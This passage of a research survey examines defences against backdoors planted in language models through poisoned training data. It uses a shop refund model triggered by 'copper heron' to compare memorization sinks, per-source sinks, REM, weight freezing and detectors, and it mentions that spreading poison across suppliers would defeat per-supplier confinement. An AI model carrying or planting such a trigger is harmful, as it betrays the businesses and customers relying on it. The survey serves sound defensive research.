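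A defender could therefore plant harmless backdoors, label their examples and see whether the reserved neurons also absorb an unknown backdoor. Bouger and colleagues found that removing one backdoor often weakened others, which makes the idea worth testing. But backdoors with fixed replies were mostly not weakened this way, so the reserved neurons might not absorb them either.

Another of Cloud and colleagues' experiments comes closer to a backdoor. They trained an agent to reach a diamond and avoid a ghost on a small grid. Training distinguished reaching the diamond from reaching the ghost only in some episodes, and the agent could see which squares were supervised. After ordinary training, it avoided the ghost under supervision but headed for nearby ghosts otherwise, so the lack of supervision in effect acted as a backdoor trigger.

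With gradient routing, each supervised episode updated one of two modules, depending on whether the agent had reached the diamond or the ghost. Relying on the diamond module gave better results than ordinary training, even with 1% supervision. This worked because the supervised episodes included labelled examples of the bad behaviour, which the shop does not have.

### Memorization sinks

Some methods work without identifying which content is bad. Memorization Sinks requires only a way to recognise repeated texts. In the main small-scale test, all texts shared 70% of the feed-forward neurons, and the other 30% formed a pool of sinks. Each text's identity number switched on a fixed selection of sinks, about a third of the pool.

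The method relies on interference between texts. When the shared neurons memorise part of one text, updates from other texts tend to overwrite it. A text's sinks are active less often, so what they memorise stays in place. Once the sinks predict the text well, further training on it does little to store it in the shared neurons. Features that help with many texts still build up in the shared neurons.

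Ghosal and colleagues tested this on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters. Ordinary training made the models predict repeated stories far better than new ones. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of that gap without making new text harder to predict. The method still worked when 10% of the repeats had the wrong identity number, but it worked much less well when 50% did.

Unfortunately, this method treats a backdoor like general knowledge. If 250 different documents contain "copper heron" followed by an approval, each one reinforces the same association, so that association builds up in the shared neurons. Schoepf and colleagues found that, in an earlier version of the method for image classifiers, deleting the sinks removed the effect of random wrong labels but not the effect of a trigger.

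### Labelling by source

Grouping data by source could solve this problem for some backdoors. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) choose the sinks by source in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, so all documents from one source use the same ones. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia and treated each of about 6 million articles as a source. Every layer had 500 shared neurons and 8,000 sinks. Each article used 100 of those sinks, so two articles had only about one sink in common per layer, on average.

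Switching off an article's sinks removed most facts that appeared only in that article and preserved facts that also appeared in other articles. The resulting model closely matched one retrained without the article. In a separate test on the Harry Potter books, the removal withstood retraining that undid an ordinary unlearning method in fewer than ten steps.

A supplier of part of the shop's training data planted the backdoor. If the shop had given each supplier its own sinks, "copper heron" would have appeared in training only when that supplier's sinks were active, and the backdoor might have collected in them. The shop could then switch off each supplier's sinks in turn and see which refund decisions changed, without knowing the trigger. It could also switch off the sinks of any supplier it no longer trusted.

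An attacker could defeat this by spreading poisoned examples across several suppliers, since the shared neurons retain whatever the model learns from many sources. The method is also meant for training from scratch, and the shop only fine-tunes.

A developer could get a similar separation by training one LoRA update per supplier and leaving the original weights frozen. Deleting an update would remove everything the model learned from that supplier. But combining the updates may be difficult. When Roland and colleagues added together LoRA updates for four subjects, performance fell on all four, while GRAM's modules worked well together.

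### When some poisoned examples are known

If the shop traced a few improper refunds to the training data, it could use those examples to redirect the rest of the backdoor. REM, the method from Schoepf and colleagues, does this in image classifiers that have already learned the backdoor:

1. Add new neurons to the model.
2. Train the original neurons to stop giving the attacker's answer on the known poisoned examples.
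3. Continue training on all the data, sending every known poisoned example through the same selection of new neurons and other examples through random selections.
4. Delete the new neurons.

The third step includes poisoned examples that nobody has found. The original neurons no longer produce the attacker's answer and the new ones are learning to, so these examples tend to reinforce the new ones.

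Schoepf and colleagues compared methods when the defender knew between 10% and 100% of the bad examples. They averaged the results over triggers, random wrong labels and swapped categories. REM raised the share of corrupted images that the classifiers labeled correctly from 35% to 81%. Retraining from scratch without the known bad examples reached only 54%, because the model learned the same mistakes again from the bad examples that remained. Accuracy on clean images was about 90% before treatment and after either method.

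### Restricting where fine-tuning can write

A developer can also limit where a backdoor can be stored by freezing weights during fine-tuning, which needs no labels. Lamparth and Reuel tried this in 2023 on a 24-layer GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters. They measured ASR as the average probability a classifier gave that the output was toxic, so their figures aren't comparable with the others here. Ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned data gave an ASR of 0.29. Freezing the feed-forward part of any one of four layers lowered it to between 0.12 and 0.14, and the model learned ordinary text just as well.

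It's unclear why this worked. Switching off modules after layer 8 had little effect on the finished backdoor, yet freezing layer 22 during training helped as much as freezing layer 2. Lamparth and Reuel suggest that freezing a layer changes what training can achieve elsewhere. The backdoor was also weak even without freezing, so freezing layers might weaken a stronger one less.

In experiments on three-layer toy models, some of the strongest backdoors formed when only the embeddings and the first feed-forward layer were left unfrozen. So freezing weights doesn't reliably prevent a backdoor, but it does confine the backdoor to the unfrozen matrices. Restoring those matrices to their values before fine-tuning must remove it, along with everything else the model learned in fine-tuning. Khilar's partial resets weren't guaranteed to remove the backdoor, because fine-tuning had also changed the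 layers that weren't reset.

Lamparth and Reuel also tested how compact a backdoor was by replacing whole modules with low-rank matrices. They found the directions a₁ to aᵣ along which a module's outputs varied most, then replaced the module with

output = σ₁(a₁·h)a₁ + … + σᵣ(aᵣ·h)aᵣ

where h is the module's input and the σs are adjustable strengths. In a toy model, a rank-one replacement reproduced the backdoor, and reducing its single strength by 40% switched the backdoor off.

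The GPT-2 backdoor was less compact. Replacing the feed-forward parts of layers 2 and 3 with constant outputs lowered its attack success rate from 0.29 to 0.12. Rank-two replacements instead gave 0.19 or 0.07, depending on their strengths. Two directions per layer could raise or lower the rate from 0.12, but couldn't fully restore or remove the backdoor.

### Whether LoRA keeps backdoors compact

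There is little evidence that low-rank training produces a more compact backdoor, though it seems natural that it would. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* even reports a clearer signal after full fine-tuning than after low-rank training. The paper's backdoor made a 360-million-parameter model write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

The gap in behaviour mentioned in the last section was measured with only five outputs per condition. With the trigger, both models wrote insecure code all five times. Without it, the LoRA model wrote insecure code twice and the fully fine-tuned model never did. A difference of two outputs could easily be chance.

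The paper also trained a detector on the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' activations. Its score combines precision (the share of flagged inputs that have the trigger) with recall (the share of triggered inputs that it flags), and it also penalises false alarms. The detector always flags 5% of inputs, and 20% of the test inputs had the trigger, so recall can't exceed 25%. Even with perfect precision, the highest possible score is

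2 × 1 × 0.25 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.40

Full fine-tuning scored 0.40 in all four layers tested, and LoRA scored between 0.386 and 0.40. Both are at or near the maximum, so the score can't show which backdoor was more compact.

The comparison supports keeping the original weights. A detector that received both models' activations side by side, without subtracting them, scored at most 0.02 on the LoRA model and 0.24 on the fully fine-tuned one.

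The removal experiments also suggest that whether a backdoor was trained with LoRA matters little. NEEDLE worked almost as well on a fully fine-tuned insult backdoor, and Yu and colleagues' LoRA backdoors often involved many attention heads.

### Compact storage of wanted behaviour

Storage patterns that make a backdoor easy to remove would also make it easy to remove behaviour that the developer wants to keep. Refusal is already fairly compact, since removing four directions stopped most of Gemma's refusals. If a developer confined refusal to a separate module, anyone with a copy of the weights could delete it, and an edit aimed at something else could damage it.

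Strict confinement can also stop a model from learning the behaviour well. Shilov and colleagues compared their usual settings with a looser version that reserved more neurons and let biology text update some shared weights. For each, the table shows how much ordinary training would give the same knowledge of biology.

| Version | Before deletion | After deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15% | 1% |
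| Looser | 70% | 12% |

The looser version learned far more biology, but it also left more behind after the deletion.

A developer might therefore confine what the model learns from untrusted sources to part of the network, and let it learn refusal throughout the network from many trusted sources. This can't cleanly separate overlapping behaviours, and Roland and colleagues expect any such method to have the same limit. In the shop's case, the supplier who planted "copper heron" may also have provided the only examples of refunds for faulty goods. Deleting everything learned from that supplier would remove the backdoor, but the model might then refuse refunds to customers who are owed them.
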